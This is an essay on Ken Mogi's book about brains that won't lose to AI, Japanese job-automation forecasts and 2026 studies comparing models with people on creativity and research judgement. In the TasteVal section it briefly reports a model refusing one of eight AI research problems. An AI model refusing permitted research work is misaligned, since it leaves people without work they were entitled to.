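# Ken Mogi's 人工知能に負けない脳 (A Brain That Won't Lose to AI)

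## The book and the Japanese debate it entered in 2015

*人工知能に負けない脳* (A Brain That Won't Lose to AI) is a popular book of the mid-2010s by the Japanese neuroscientist and broadcaster Ken Mogi. Mogi told working readers which human abilities artificial intelligence (AI) could not replace, and urged them to train those abilities. He was writing during what Japanese commentators call the third AI boom, a surge of interest in the 2010s set off by deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data.

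Mogi was born in Tokyo in 1962 and studied both science and law at the University of Tokyo. He is a senior researcher at Sony Computer Science Laboratories and a professor at his old university, according to the author's note to his *50歳からの「一生使える脳」のつくり方* (2026), a paperback on keeping the brain active after fifty. He mainly studies qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Many Japanese know him from television. In January 2006 he began presenting an NHK documentary series on leading professionals, on which he talked with many company heads, according to MURC's *脳から考える経営* (2022), an interview in a consulting firm's journal about the future of Japanese management.

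A search found no library record, publisher's description, table of contents, excerpt or dated review of the book, so its publisher, length, chapters and exact list of skills remain unconfirmed. In *脳はAIにできないことをする* (2025), Mogi names five powers, including asking questions and judging. These cannot establish which skills the earlier book listed, because he chose them about ten years later for readers who were already using AI.

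### The third AI boom

AI research began in the 1950s, ran into the limits of its early methods and stagnated from the end of the 1980s. Masakazu Kobayashi, an analyst at the KDDI Research Institute, told the Tokyo policy institute NIRA for *The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the revival began in 2006 with deep learning. He said Japanese universities and companies had missed their chance to adopt the method at the start. In *What is Needed for AI Literacy?* (2016), the economist Yoko Konishi wrote that the third AI boom began in 2013 and that the term "AI" came into wide use across Japanese society only in 2015.

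Books for general readers were part of that spread. In March 2015 Yutaka Matsuo, a deep learning researcher at the University of Tokyo, published *人工知能は人間を超えるか* (Will AI Surpass Humans?), which explains the new technique and discusses what intelligence is and what a human being is. Reiko Kanda, NIRA's executive vice president, wrote that the idea of AI passing human intelligence by 2045 had set off an international debate. That debate is about the singularity, a predicted point after which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. Kanda also pointed to developments in Japan, such as SoftBank's Pepper robots selling out within minutes.

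To somebody with a job and a mortgage, 2045 was a long way off. Forecasts about employment had a shorter horizon.

### Where the figure of half of all jobs came from

The best-known forecast came from Oxford, where Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that computers could take over 47% of American jobs. Their estimate became the model for the Japanese ones.

They took 702 occupations from O\*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor that rates what each occupation demands of workers. With a group of machine learning researchers, they chose the 70 they felt most confident about and labelled each by hand, 1 for automatable and 0 for not. An occupation got a 1 only if the group thought that existing computer-controlled equipment, given enough data, could do every task in it.

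Next they described each occupation by nine O\*NET ratings. They had chosen these to stand for three automation bottlenecks, meaning kinds of task that they expected machines to find hard:

- Perception and manipulation, for which they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces.
- Creative intelligence, for which they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence, for which they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

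They then fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier to the 70 labelled cases. The model gives each occupation a score f, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts into a probability that the occupation can be automated. A score of zero means even odds, and higher scores bring the probability closer to 1. The relationship between the ratings and the score can be non-linear, so originality, for example, can matter a great deal in one kind of job and hardly at all in another. Frey and Osborne applied the fitted model to all 702 occupations and called a probability above 0.7 high risk. High-risk occupations held 47% of US employment, those between 0.3 and 0.7 held 19%, and those below 0.3 held 33%. They thought the high-risk jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two".

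As a check, Frey and Osborne fitted the model to half of the labelled occupations, predicted the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. The average score was 0.894, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the experts labelled jobs consistently and that the nine ratings capture what they had in mind, but it doesn't show that their labels were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can judge whether an occupation is truly automatable until somebody has automated it. They also declined to forecast how many jobs would exist in future, and looked only at which jobs in the 2010 mix a computer might do.

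The Japanese counterpart to Frey and Osborne's study appeared on 2 December 2015, probably after Mogi's book. Nomura Research Institute's *日本の労働人口の49％が人工知能やロボット等で代替可能に* (2015) estimated that 49% of Japan's workforce was in occupations that AI or robots could replace within ten to twenty years. Working with Frey and Osborne, the institute ran the same kind of analysis on survey data for 601 Japanese occupations, each described by at least thirty people. It counted an occupation as replaceable if the probability of a computer doing all of one worker's duties was at least 66%. This threshold was slightly lower than Frey and Osborne's, so the two-point difference between the Japanese and American figures means little.

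Nomura rated occupations as hard to replace if they call for arranging and creating abstract concepts, as in the arts, history or philosophy, or if they depend on cooperation, understanding others, persuasion, negotiation or a service attitude. It rated work that needs no special knowledge as replaceable, along with data analysis and other orderly, systematic operations. The institute listed a hundred examples of each. The replaceable occupations included bank tellers, accounting clerks, taxi drivers and supermarket staff. Those rated hard to replace included surgeons, nursery teachers, copywriters and graphic designers, as well as university teachers, critics and television personalities, three occupations that cover most of Mogi's own work.

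According to Nomura's release, the 49% covers technical possibility alone and leaves out labour supply, demand and other social conditions. The press took up the figure eagerly, often as a story about AI stealing jobs, as the education service Shingakunet (2018) noted in a supplement on the forecast. But Nomura's researchers had started from the problem of Japan's shrinking workforce, and Nomura Research Institute's later slides argued that automation could rescue only 49% of the workforce from the coming labour shortage.

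Other estimates show how much the results depend on method. David (2015), in *Computer technology and probable job destructions in Japan*, estimated that about 55% of Japanese jobs were at risk. Japan's labour ministry, MHLW, compares Nomura's 49% with a study of OECD countries by Melanie Arntz and colleagues, who found only 9% of jobs at high risk and thought even that might be too high. At a ministry hearing, summarised in MHLW's *第３回労働政策基本部会（12月5日開催）ヒアリング概要*, Professor Yamamoto of Keio University objected that warnings in the Frey and Osborne line rest on subjective predictions. They also ignore what the new technology costs and what jobs it might create. His objection is fair, and it also applies to the list of safe occupations, which comes from the same expert judgements as the list of those at risk.

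### What Japanese experts expected

NIRA interviewed its five experts in May and June 2015, before the Nomura figure existed, and they were already far apart.

Noriko Arai of the National Institute of Informatics gave the starkest warning about office work. She directed a project to build an AI that could pass the University of Tokyo entrance examination. After two years of mock exams, the system had standard scores of around 50 in each subject, where 50 is the average, and did comparatively well in subjects that reward memory, such as world history. She estimated that, with a suitable choice of subjects, it had an 80% chance of getting into 80% of Japan's private universities. She inferred from a score of 53 that AI at this level could replace around 30% of white-collar staff. Companies would have to either protect their employees and become less competitive or hand most office duties to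 machines. She did not explain in the interview how she converted an exam score into a share of jobs, so the 30% is best read as an informed guess.

Arai compared deep learning to principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for reducing data to its main patterns, and held that it would never understand meaning. Her two claims are consistent, and together they pose a problem for any book meant to reassure readers. If a system can outscore the average applicant without understanding anything, then understanding offers little protection to workers whose jobs never required much of it.

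Matsuo was more optimistic. He regarded AI as a tool that carries out goals people set, and found it hard to imagine one AI creating another, as in the singularity. He also thought an ageing country had more to gain from automation than one with plenty of workers. Kobayashi worried about missiles that choose their own targets and about public money going to AI institutes that existed only for show.

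Two of the five rejected the kind of boundary that Mogi's advice depends on. Masahiko Tsukamoto, a specialist in wearable computers at Kobe University, said that computers could already reproduce human emotional, conceptual and intuitive abilities adequately and were close to surpassing them. This was a bold claim in 2015, and he gave no example. Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo said that people had long tried to give humans and machines the work each did best, but that a clear division was now difficult to draw because machines could decide for themselves what to learn. He noted that cars outrun people and planes fly, and advised against being defensive about a technology that was quite likely to surpass human abilities as well.

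### Three claims in one piece of advice

Mogi's title is more or less defensive, since it implies a contest that a brain can be kept from losing. In outline, he left machines the work they could do, reserved a set of abilities for people, and told readers to practise them. This advice holds only if machines lack those abilities, employers keep paying people to use them, and ordinary readers can improve them by trying.

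Showing that machines cannot do a task would require tests of current systems on the task as it occurs at work, and a reason to expect the gap to last. Frey and Osborne offered reasons to expect it to last, but only for ten or twenty years. Robots still had trouble with cluttered rooms, irregular objects and recovering from their own mistakes, such as dropping something. Programs that conversed in text had so far failed to convince the judges of an annual contest that they were human. Frey and Osborne held that machines could in principle be creative, and that producing novelty was not especially hard. The obstacle was stating what people value clearly enough to put it into a program. These reasons support a forecast about engineering, which is much weaker than a claim about what machines can ever do.

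Their own paper shows how such forecasts can go wrong. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave the left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

Mogi's own list is unconfirmed, so it can't be matched item by item to the three bottlenecks, but the bottlenecks show how precise such a list has to be. "Dealing with people" would be too loose, since cashiers and telemarketers do that all day and Frey and Osborne still put them in the high-risk group. The social bottleneck covered only work that needs real persuasion, negotiation or care. "Having ideas" is also too loose if judging an idea's worth is harder than producing a new one. Bodily skill protects workers only in certain surroundings, such as cluttered homes. Employers can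 sometimes remove this bottleneck by rearranging the job, however skilled the worker is. Warehouses have flat floors, and the robot maker Kiva Systems got round the problem of navigation by sticking bar codes on them. Builders in Japan were moving construction work into factories, where conditions vary less and robots can cope.

The claim that employers will go on paying for abilities machines lack would need support from wages and vacancies, tracked over years in which machines improved, because something can be beyond machines and still earn very little. Frey and Osborne found that pay and education were lower in the occupations most exposed to automation, but that describes the labour market of 2010. Japan SPOTLIGHT (2016), an English-language economic magazine, cited the Harvard economist David Deming and the OECD for the view that communication and teamwork are much less likely to be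 replaced, but this mainly concerns what machines can do rather than what employers will pay for.

In Frey and Osborne's economic model, output is (S + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where S is labour in tasks that computers can do, C is the stock of computers, N is labour in tasks that bottlenecks keep computers from doing, and β is between 0 and 1. One more unit of bottleneck labour therefore adds β × ((S + C)/N)^(1−β) to output. As computers get cheaper, C grows and bottleneck work becomes more valuable. But workers pushed out of S move into N, and each arrival lowers the value of adding another. A book that persuades many people to train the same few skills also adds to N. Measurement is needed to determine which effect is larger, and Frey and Osborne chose this form of equation because it was easy to handle.

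The job forecasts don't show whether a reader can train the skill. The O\*NET ratings describe what occupations require. They record that a fashion designer needs originality, but not whether an accounts clerk can acquire it from a book. Testing that would require a trial comparing people who practise the skill with similar people who don't, and measuring the results in their work some months later, not just in the exercises.

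Japanese officials nevertheless made the same assumption as Mogi. The labour ministry's 2017 white paper called for improving the communication skills that are hard for AI to replace. Arai was less sure that schooling could develop such abilities. She told NIRA that families might stop paying for university if spending on education failed to produce the creativity that employers demanded.

Yamamoto's evidence to the ministry suggests a further obstacle, more in the workplace than in the brain. As Japanese companies replaced regular employees with part-time and contract staff, they broke varied jobs down into routine ones. He expected AI to hit those workers especially hard. Their jobs also give them the fewest chances to practise anything a machine cannot do.

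## Reception in Japan and Mogi's later versions of the argument

There is no evidence of how many such workers read Mogi's book. Three searches by title found no review, reader rating, sales figure or translation. Mogi's fame doesn't show that this book sold well, because a famous author's books don't all sell. At a public discussion in July 2025, recorded in Hitachi's *デジタル・AI時代の生きがいを考える* (2025), Mogi said that his *IKIGAI* (2017), written in English about the Japanese idea of a reason for living, had come out in 35 countries and had spent 38 weeks at number one in Germany the year before. Those figures concern a different book with a mostly foreign readership.

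The author's note in Tokuma Shoten's English rights listing for Mogi's 2025 book, *Human Brain Is Capable of What AI Is Not*, names five of his earlier books but not *A Brain That Won't Lose to AI*. Because such notes are short, the omission is only weak evidence that the book was not a major one in his career. Its slogan reappeared in the blurb for his 2020 illustrated guide to the brain, which promised to teach readers how to use their brains without losing to AI. That guide has an average of 4.18 from 11 ratings on Margins, a book-listing site.

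### Arai's answer: learn to read

Noriko Arai's *Artificial Intelligence vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks* (2018), a book on the same worry, did reach a mass audience. Arai had given NIRA the bleakest forecast for office work in 2015. Her book sold more than 300,000 copies in Japan, according to its publisher. It won the 2019 Business Book Award and a prize from the Japan Essayists Club, and the publisher sold the Chinese, Korean and Thai rights.

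By then Arai's entrance-exam system had reached a standard score of 57.1, which on a normal curve is higher than the scores of about three-quarters of candidates, but it couldn't solve the University of Tokyo's questions. Arai still held that AI cannot understand meaning, and argued that the singularity would never come.

That would leave reading for meaning to people. To check whether they could do it, Arai led the development of a Reading Skill Test and surveyed 25,000 people. According to one of her section headings, one in three cannot read a simple text. In another heading, she asks whether humans can do the jobs that AI can't. Mogi's advice presupposes that they can, or can learn to. If they could not, Arai expected a divided white-collar workforce, disappearing companies and an "AI Great Depression".

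Without results from earlier years on the same test, Arai's single survey can't show the decline in reading comprehension that the publisher describes. Still, teachers can use the test to measure reading before and after a course of lessons, whereas a general call to train the brain gives them nothing to measure. Arai's second book, *AIに負けない子どもを育てる* (Raising Children Who Won't Lose to AI, 2019), whose title closely echoes Mogi's, explains the test and describes lessons she taught in primary and junior high schools. Hiroyuki Nakajima, who teaches engineering at Kindai University, recommended it to students and staff in June 2024. Without citing data, he wrote that generative AI had advanced remarkably since 2019 but that he felt people's reading had deteriorated even faster.

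Arai's advice has held up better than her claims about machines. The editor Kenta Nagakura reported in his newsletter that in 2026 ChatGPT scored high enough to come first in the entrance exams of the universities of Tokyo and Kyoto, after failing them in 2024. Reading comprehension, at least as exams measure it, therefore no longer clearly separates people from machines. Workers still need it, because somebody who misreads a contract can't tell whether a machine has summarised it correctly.

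### Two talks in May 2019

In two talks five days apart, Mogi looked for the human advantage over AI in feelings and values, which exams don't measure.

The first was a lecture at Soka University on 23 May 2019. Mogi told students that the psychologist Charles Spearman had shown that high intelligence is a power of concentration, and that AI was developing in that direction. He said human brains were developing differently, and that an excellent brain needed more than concentration, memory and calculation. He discussed emotional labour, work in which people manage their own feelings to affect someone else's, such as smiling at a customer while angry. He said the frontal lobes govern this control, and that people were expected to value it more and more, even above intelligence. He didn't say who expected this, and he cited no data on wages or job vacancies.

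Mogi gave the second talk on 28 May to a members-only business salon at Roppongi Hills in Tokyo. Junko Io's summary, *The Future of Human Beings Changed by AI*, survives in a rough English translation. In this talk he was more careful about Spearman, whose 1904 paper used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to explain why people who are good at one school subject tend to be good at others. The link to the frontal lobes came from modern brain imaging.

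Mogi also said that AIs "never get angry no matter how much we make them work", which weakens the case for emotional labour. If a customer only wants patience and a pleasant manner, a machine can provide both without having to suppress any anger. Skill in emotional labour protects workers only in jobs where the other person cares that a human is making the effort, and Mogi didn't discuss which jobs those are.

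Mogi told the Soka students that empathy was probably more cultural than biological, so men could acquire as much of it as women in the right surroundings. He recommended drama lessons as a way to learn social skills, citing a choir of pupils from a Florida high school who sang at the 2018 Tony Awards after a mass shooting at their school. The example includes no comparison with pupils who never took drama.

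At the salon, three and a half years before ChatGPT, Mogi spent much of his time on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had held back as too dangerous. He thought the danger was the amount of text it could produce. He imagined his friend, the critic Kazuyo Katsuma, waking up to 10,000 one-star reviews of her new book, and an internet with 10,000 machine-written texts for every human one.

Mogi's main theme was the evaluation function, the rule that scores an AI system's output during training. In chess or shogi the rule is simple, because winning is good. For a self-driving car, somebody must decide whether the safety of the passengers comes before that of people in the road, and Mogi expected that any carmaker that revealed its rule would be ruined. People rarely state their own rules. Mogi knew a venture capitalist, for example, who backed one applicant in 500 and couldn't explain the choice.

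Mogi concluded that humans have to set the criteria and that departing from them is human-like. He illustrated the second point with a brilliant chess player who never became world champion because he did too many other things, including mathematics at Oxford. In his undated research statement at Sony CSL, Mogi puts a related idea in scientific terms. He describes the brain's evaluation function as multifaceted, robust and distributed, and asks how personality develops from it. The idea would be awkward as career advice, because employers also judge people by criteria.

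The first lesson is partly right. Mogi said AI couldn't proceed without an explicitly defined evaluation function, but developers can train a model without writing the criteria down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions serve as the score. People still have to supply the preferences. Mogi himself didn't reserve all judgement for humans. In 2019 he told the salon that AI could help select university applicants, and he saw a large business opportunity in it.

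### Conscious supremacy

After ChatGPT's release, Mogi turned to the more basic question of what consciousness does if a system without it can hold a conversation. He addresses this question in *Artificial intelligence, human cognition, and conscious supremacy* (2024), published in *Frontiers in Psychology*. He assumes from the start that large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to write and answer questions from huge amounts of text, are not conscious.

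Mogi explains the success of large language models (LLMs) by comparing it to practised skill. People usually need conscious attention to learn something new, but largely do without it once they have learned. An LLM has already learned from vast amounts of text, so in principle it could produce its output unconsciously. Even human speech is partly unconscious. Mogi cites the psychologist Max Velmans, who noted that a minute of talking involves 10,000 to 15,000 neuromuscular events, far more than a speaker could consciously direct. Everyday language also has words for most of the concepts that matter to people, which may be why a system that models language can represent so much about the world. The comparison with skill explains fluent phrasing better than sensible answers to new questions, and Mogi acknowledges that people are normally conscious when they converse.

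To find out what is left for consciousness, he proposes elimination. Let A₁, A₂ and so on up to A_N be the sets of computations that existing AI systems can perform. Their union is A, and X is everything in the space of human computations that lies outside A:

X = Aᶜ, where A = A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ A_N

Each new AI system can only shrink X or leave it unchanged, and nothing in the formula prevents X from ending up empty. In Mogi's text, X contains the computations unique to humans, some of which people may perform unconsciously, but the caption to his diagram describes X as the domain unique to consciousness. Even if elimination shows what machines can't yet do, it can't show that consciousness is the reason.

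The name "conscious supremacy" comes from quantum supremacy, the ability of a quantum computer to solve problems that an ordinary computer could solve only in an impractically long time. Mogi similarly defines conscious supremacy as the domain of computations that conscious processes can carry out but that systems without consciousness cannot in any practical time. He suggests that this advantage could be one reason consciousness evolved. His argument doesn't require quantum effects in the brain.

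He proposes five kinds of cognition as candidates:

- Flexible control of attention.
- Robust handling of new contexts, including learning new skills.
- Choice and decision-making, which includes vetoing an action that would be wrong in the circumstances.
- Cognition that integrates information from many senses, since conscious activity typically involves large areas of the brain working together.
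- Embodied cognition, which depends on having a body that senses and acts, and which may also involve unconscious processes.

Driving combines several of these, and Mogi suggests that fully self-driving cars might be impossible without conscious human intervention. Five years earlier, he had shown the Soka students a Waymo video and told them the company was building a system in which traffic accidents would never happen.

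Mogi develops the conscious side of his quantum analogy much less than the quantum side. Shor's algorithm, which runs on quantum computers, finds the prime factors of large numbers far faster than any known method for ordinary computers. Mogi's conscious counterpart is the binding problem, which is how the brain combines features that it processes in separate circuits, such as yellow and the shape of a Volkswagen Beetle. The possible combinations multiply quickly, as they do in factoring. But he offers no algorithm for the brain and no estimate of how long an unconscious system would need. He illustrated the problem with a picture from DALL-E, an image generator, after asking it for a yellow Beetle among cars of other shapes and colours. If the picture came out as he wanted, an unconscious system had put the right colour on the right car, though drawing a scene is different from perceiving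 one.

None of this shows that any task needs consciousness rather than merely being accompanied by it in humans. To show that, an experimenter would have to remove awareness, leave the rest of the brain's processing intact, and find that performance collapses. Mogi reports no such experiment. Velmans, whom he cites, concluded in 1991 that it was unclear whether consciousness was necessary even for perception, learning or creativity. *Cognition and Consciousness Entwined* (2023) comes closer to supporting Mogi. It argues from simulations that conscious phenomena are crucial to certain efficiencies in cognition, and Mogi's definition depends on efficiency. But a simulation can't establish that the brain gets its efficiency in the same way.

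Machine performance doesn't settle the matter either. Mogi concedes that some self-learning systems already seem to acquire new skills and make decisions in new contexts, which is the second item on his list. He adds that, as AI approaches human-level generality, researchers might have to consider whether it has become conscious. No result could then count against him, because whenever a machine masters a task, he can say either that the task never needed consciousness or that the machine is conscious. Only an independent test for consciousness would solve this problem. *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers* (2024) suggests that such a test would be hard to devise, since it proposes that a highly capable LLM-type system could show a complex state like a conscious agent's while being unconscious. Mogi acknowledges that his paper "has not yet specifically identified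 computations unique to consciousness".

He nevertheless concludes that, to help align AI with human intentions and values, developers should build it for everything outside conscious supremacy and leave the rest to people. AI would then serve as an extension of the brain's unconscious processes, and Mogi sees reinforcement learning from human feedback as an early example of this division of labour. He doubts that building artificial consciousness would help. He also accepts that restricting AI to non-conscious operations wouldn't guarantee alignment, which also depends on developers and other interested parties.

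Without a list of conscious tasks, however, a developer can't know what to leave out. The rule also adds little under Mogi's own definition. Conscious supremacy covers only tasks that unconscious machines can't perform in any practical time, so nobody needs to forbid machines to try them, and any task machines can perform falls outside the rule. A case for keeping people in charge of certain decisions would need another basis, such as accountability.

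Other writers disagree about whether unconscious AI is safer. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) goes further than Mogi and recommends designing AI so that no theory of consciousness could ever apply to it. Only humans would then have the ultimate value that comes with consciousness, and AI systems would be their caretakers rather than their rivals. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) presents the opposite case, citing the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's argument that human empathy depends on the capacity for subjective experience. If he is right, an AI without such experience would lack something that restrains people from harming one another. The disagreement is about whether concern for others requires feeling, which Mogi's paper doesn't address.

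### From rival to tool

Mogi's next book for general readers, *脳はAIにできないことをする* (The Brain Does What AI Cannot), came out in March 2025. Its subtitle is about mastering AI through five powers: questioning, vocabulary, judgement, doubt and "intelligence", an English loanword that the publisher's description doesn't define. There are more records of this book than of its predecessor. The National Diet Library's record lists nine prefectural libraries, an e-book and a 2026 audio edition for visually impaired readers. These listings show that the book is available, but not how many people have read it.

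These five powers can be compared only with the 2019 talks and the 2024 paper, because the earlier book's list is unconfirmed. Judgement corresponds to choice and decision-making in the paper. Doubt also has a precedent there, since Mogi noted that LLMs state falsehoods and that people can usually judge how confident to be in their own statements. The five powers include "intelligence" but not control of the emotions, which he had expected to outrank intelligence. They also omit the body and the senses.

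Questioning and vocabulary are new. Vocabulary is a surprising choice, because Mogi had just argued that a machine could produce language without consciousness. It makes more sense as a skill for using AI, since a person with precise words can give a model better instructions, even if the model knows more words. The same is true of questioning, which has become common advice in Japan. Nagakura also holds that being clever now means posing questions, where it once meant producing answers. On this reading, a skill can be worth having even when machines share it, which is a more defensible claim than the one implied by the 2015 title. But in its description of the book, the publisher also advises readers to specialise in what only humans can do, which repeats the older claim. The description hedges this by saying, in the English listing, that the author "would like to think" there is still plenty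 that the brain can do and AI can't.

Mogi's latest dated statements on the subject come from the Hitachi discussion in Osaka on 17 July 2025, and a news search found none from 2026. He said that choices reflect values and that values belong to humans. He suggested that nobody would let an AI choose their life partner. Jun Abe, an executive vice president of Hitachi, replied that matching apps had been doing well lately, but agreed that people must make the final decision. Mogi also wanted humans to stay involved wherever failure would be serious. His example was Apollo 13, whose astronauts got home by a method nobody had used before, and he doubted that AI alone could judge what to do in such an exceptional case. He added that *ikigai* was probably independent of any evaluation function. This moves part of his argument away from competition with AI, because a person can enjoy work that a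 machine does better.

Mogi's argument was weaker on bodily skill. He said that intuition comes from the body, and that people say AI can't easily replace the unspoken knowledge veterans build up on the job. But Abe had just described a system that listens to pumps and advises staff to check the filter when it detects a sound like a croaking frog. He then described another, built with the air-conditioner maker Daikin, that learned how experienced maintenance workers trace a fault through the design drawings. Abe said it identifies the cause and a remedy within ten seconds, with over 90% accuracy. Mogi welcomed both systems and said the first would let everyone use the veterans' skills.

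## How the claims stand after large language models

The systems Abe described each dealt with one kind of equipment. Large language models are general, so they are a harder test for the abilities that Mogi reserves for people in his later work: having ideas, judging by intuition, handling feelings and using a body.

### Ideas

Psychologists measure the production of ideas with divergent thinking tests, which score how many ideas someone gives in answer to an open prompt and how original they are. One of the quickest, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A program turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects which other words it tends to appear with, and calculates the cosine of the angle between every two vectors. Words used in similar ways have a cosine near 1. Ten words make 45 pairs, and the score is:

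100 × (1 − average cosine of the 45 pairs)

In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues compared 100,000 people on this task with models released up to June 2025. Several leading models beat the average person, but none matched the average of the more creative half. More creative people therefore still had an advantage over these models, but a book for the general public can't make all its readers that creative.

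Making models larger may not be enough to close the gap. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models and found that creativity scores rose with model size, but by less and less. They had to estimate the sizes of the commercial models, and the newest American models they tested, ChatGPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than the leading models of late 2026.

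Results also depend on how researchers run the test. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, some won by people and others by machines, and attributes the contradiction largely to differences in method. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, for example, chatbots scored higher on average than people when asked for unusual uses of everyday objects. Their best answers also scored significantly higher than people's best, but that second lead disappeared once people had fairer instructions and a fairer time limit.

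People have a clearer advantage when researchers compare many answers at once. In the study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope", and more than 90% of those from its successor GPT-4-turbo contained "ocean". The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of their lists. A model has no memory of its earlier lists, so it keeps producing the same likely words. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random, reduced the repetition and lifted GPT-4's average score above those of 72% of the people.

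Switching to another company's model doesn't solve the problem. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 now-old models. Individually, the models did as well as people or better, but their answers were far more alike than people's. Telling the models to be more creative helped only slightly.

Researchers dispute how far this sameness goes. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a well-known claim that models share a "hivemind". They objected that its measurements had no human baseline, and that the software rates answers to the same prompt as similar even when the ideas differ. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. But of the 750 metaphors about time they collected from 15 models, 80.5% compared it to a river. People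 might favour rivers too, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Still, someone who takes a model's first suggestion is likely to get the same one as their competitors.

### Intuition

Mogi told his salon audience in 2019 that AI couldn't proceed without an explicit rule for scoring its work, and in 2025 he traced intuition to the body. Scientists use something like intuition when they decide which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models make that decision on eight open-ended AI research problems.

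Jaffe and Sherburn separated judgement from programming skill. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one specialised chip. The 24 human experts worked with the same coding AI under the same limits. They were first paid to read up on the field, and at least two of them tried each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

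Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be narrow or very large. It refused one of the eight problems, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changed the result. People were still better at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any smaller improvement, whereas another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

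Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for ideas with a component that was new to the literature. They found none in 540 of the models' final submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the result does not support a claim of greater human originality.

One variant of the test bears directly on Mogi's 2019 claim. On four problems, the researchers withheld the scoring rule and told the model only that a hidden score existed. In almost every run, Claude Opus 5.0 and an older model built their own metric. Their efficiency fell by about half, although with only four problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. The missing rule didn't stop the models, but it probably made the work harder. No human attempted this version, so it can't show whether people or models cope better without a rule.

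TasteVal gives the researcher a problem and doesn't test whether it was worth choosing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Researchers' judgements defined the right answers, and Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which researchers largely agreed, so the test measures how well a model shares the profession's taste, not whether that taste is good. Even so, of these results, it best supports the advice in Mogi's 2025 book to develop judgement.

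### Feelings and the body

A machine can write a considerate reply, but the person receiving it may still want it to come from a human. The novelist Keiichiro Hirano made this argument about fiction in *Works* (2024), a magazine published by the recruitment company Recruit. He thought readers felt an emotional bond with an author living in the same era, so he found it hard to imagine AI driving people out of literature. But he was happy for AI to take over stressful work such as dealing with abusive customers.

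Hirano divides emotional labour between people and AI differently from Mogi's 2019 lecture, which treated control of the emotions as a growing human advantage. In Hirano's view, people could leave the work of staying calm on a complaints line to AI. This is one writer's opinion, and he may care more than most about who produced something because books are sold under their authors' names. An experiment that gave people identical replies, some labelled human and some labelled AI, would better test how much the source matters.

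Care work involves both feelings and physical presence. Shogo Ishikawa of Shizuoka University and his students put cameras in Aoi Care, a home near Tokyo for older people with dementia, and asked the staff to explain their actions. They also used AI to analyse the care records. They found that the staff spent much of their time asking residents for help, such as asking a keen baker to teach them how to make mugwort rice cakes. Ishikawa hopes that AI can model how expert carers think and help spread their methods to other homes. If he succeeds, inexperienced carers could learn from software what to ask, but someone would still have to be with the residents in person.

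A job that requires physical presence doesn't guarantee good pay or much control over the work. An Amazon delivery driver in Yokosuka told *Works* that his load nearly doubled within a year after the company introduced an AI app to set his route, and that he now delivered about 200 parcels a day. After fuel and tax, he earned roughly 1,000 yen an hour. He believed that drivers who knew the area could plan better routes than the app, but said Amazon wouldn't discuss it with them. Amazon did not answer the magazine's questions by its deadline.

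The care home and the delivery round are each a single workplace, and neither case included a test of a robot. They suggest how people and software may divide physical work while robots remain limited, but they don't show how long that will last.

### From abilities to jobs

Tests of single abilities can't show what will happen to jobs, which also depends on how many workers employers can find, and in Japan workers are short. Masashi Santo of the Mitsubishi Research Institute told *Works* that his team expected the country to lack 1.9 million workers in 2035, even with new technology, and to have a growing mismatch, with too many clerks and too few technical specialists and carers. This forecast, from September 2023, agrees with Nomura's 2015 forecast about clerks but can't confirm it, because it is itself a prediction and Nomura's ten-to-twenty-year window opened only in December 2025.

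They differ on how much other work can be automated. Nomura rated whole occupations and treated the need for persuasion as protection against automation. Santo's team assessed about 2,000 tasks and concluded that generative AI could also do non-routine ones, such as introducing products to customers and measuring whether a business strategy had worked. The team asked ChatGPT ten times whether AI could do each task, then corrected some of the answers. Tasks that got a yes all ten times add up to the work of 4.6 million people in 2035, and those that got at least five add up to the work of 9.3 million. Older digital technology accounts for another 5.1 million.

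Asking a model what models can do is an odd way to measure their abilities, and the estimate varies widely, from 4.6 to 9.3 million, depending on the cut-off. Santo's main point still holds despite these weaknesses. If AI takes over tasks rather than whole jobs, no occupation is completely safe, so a list of safe occupations is the wrong guide.

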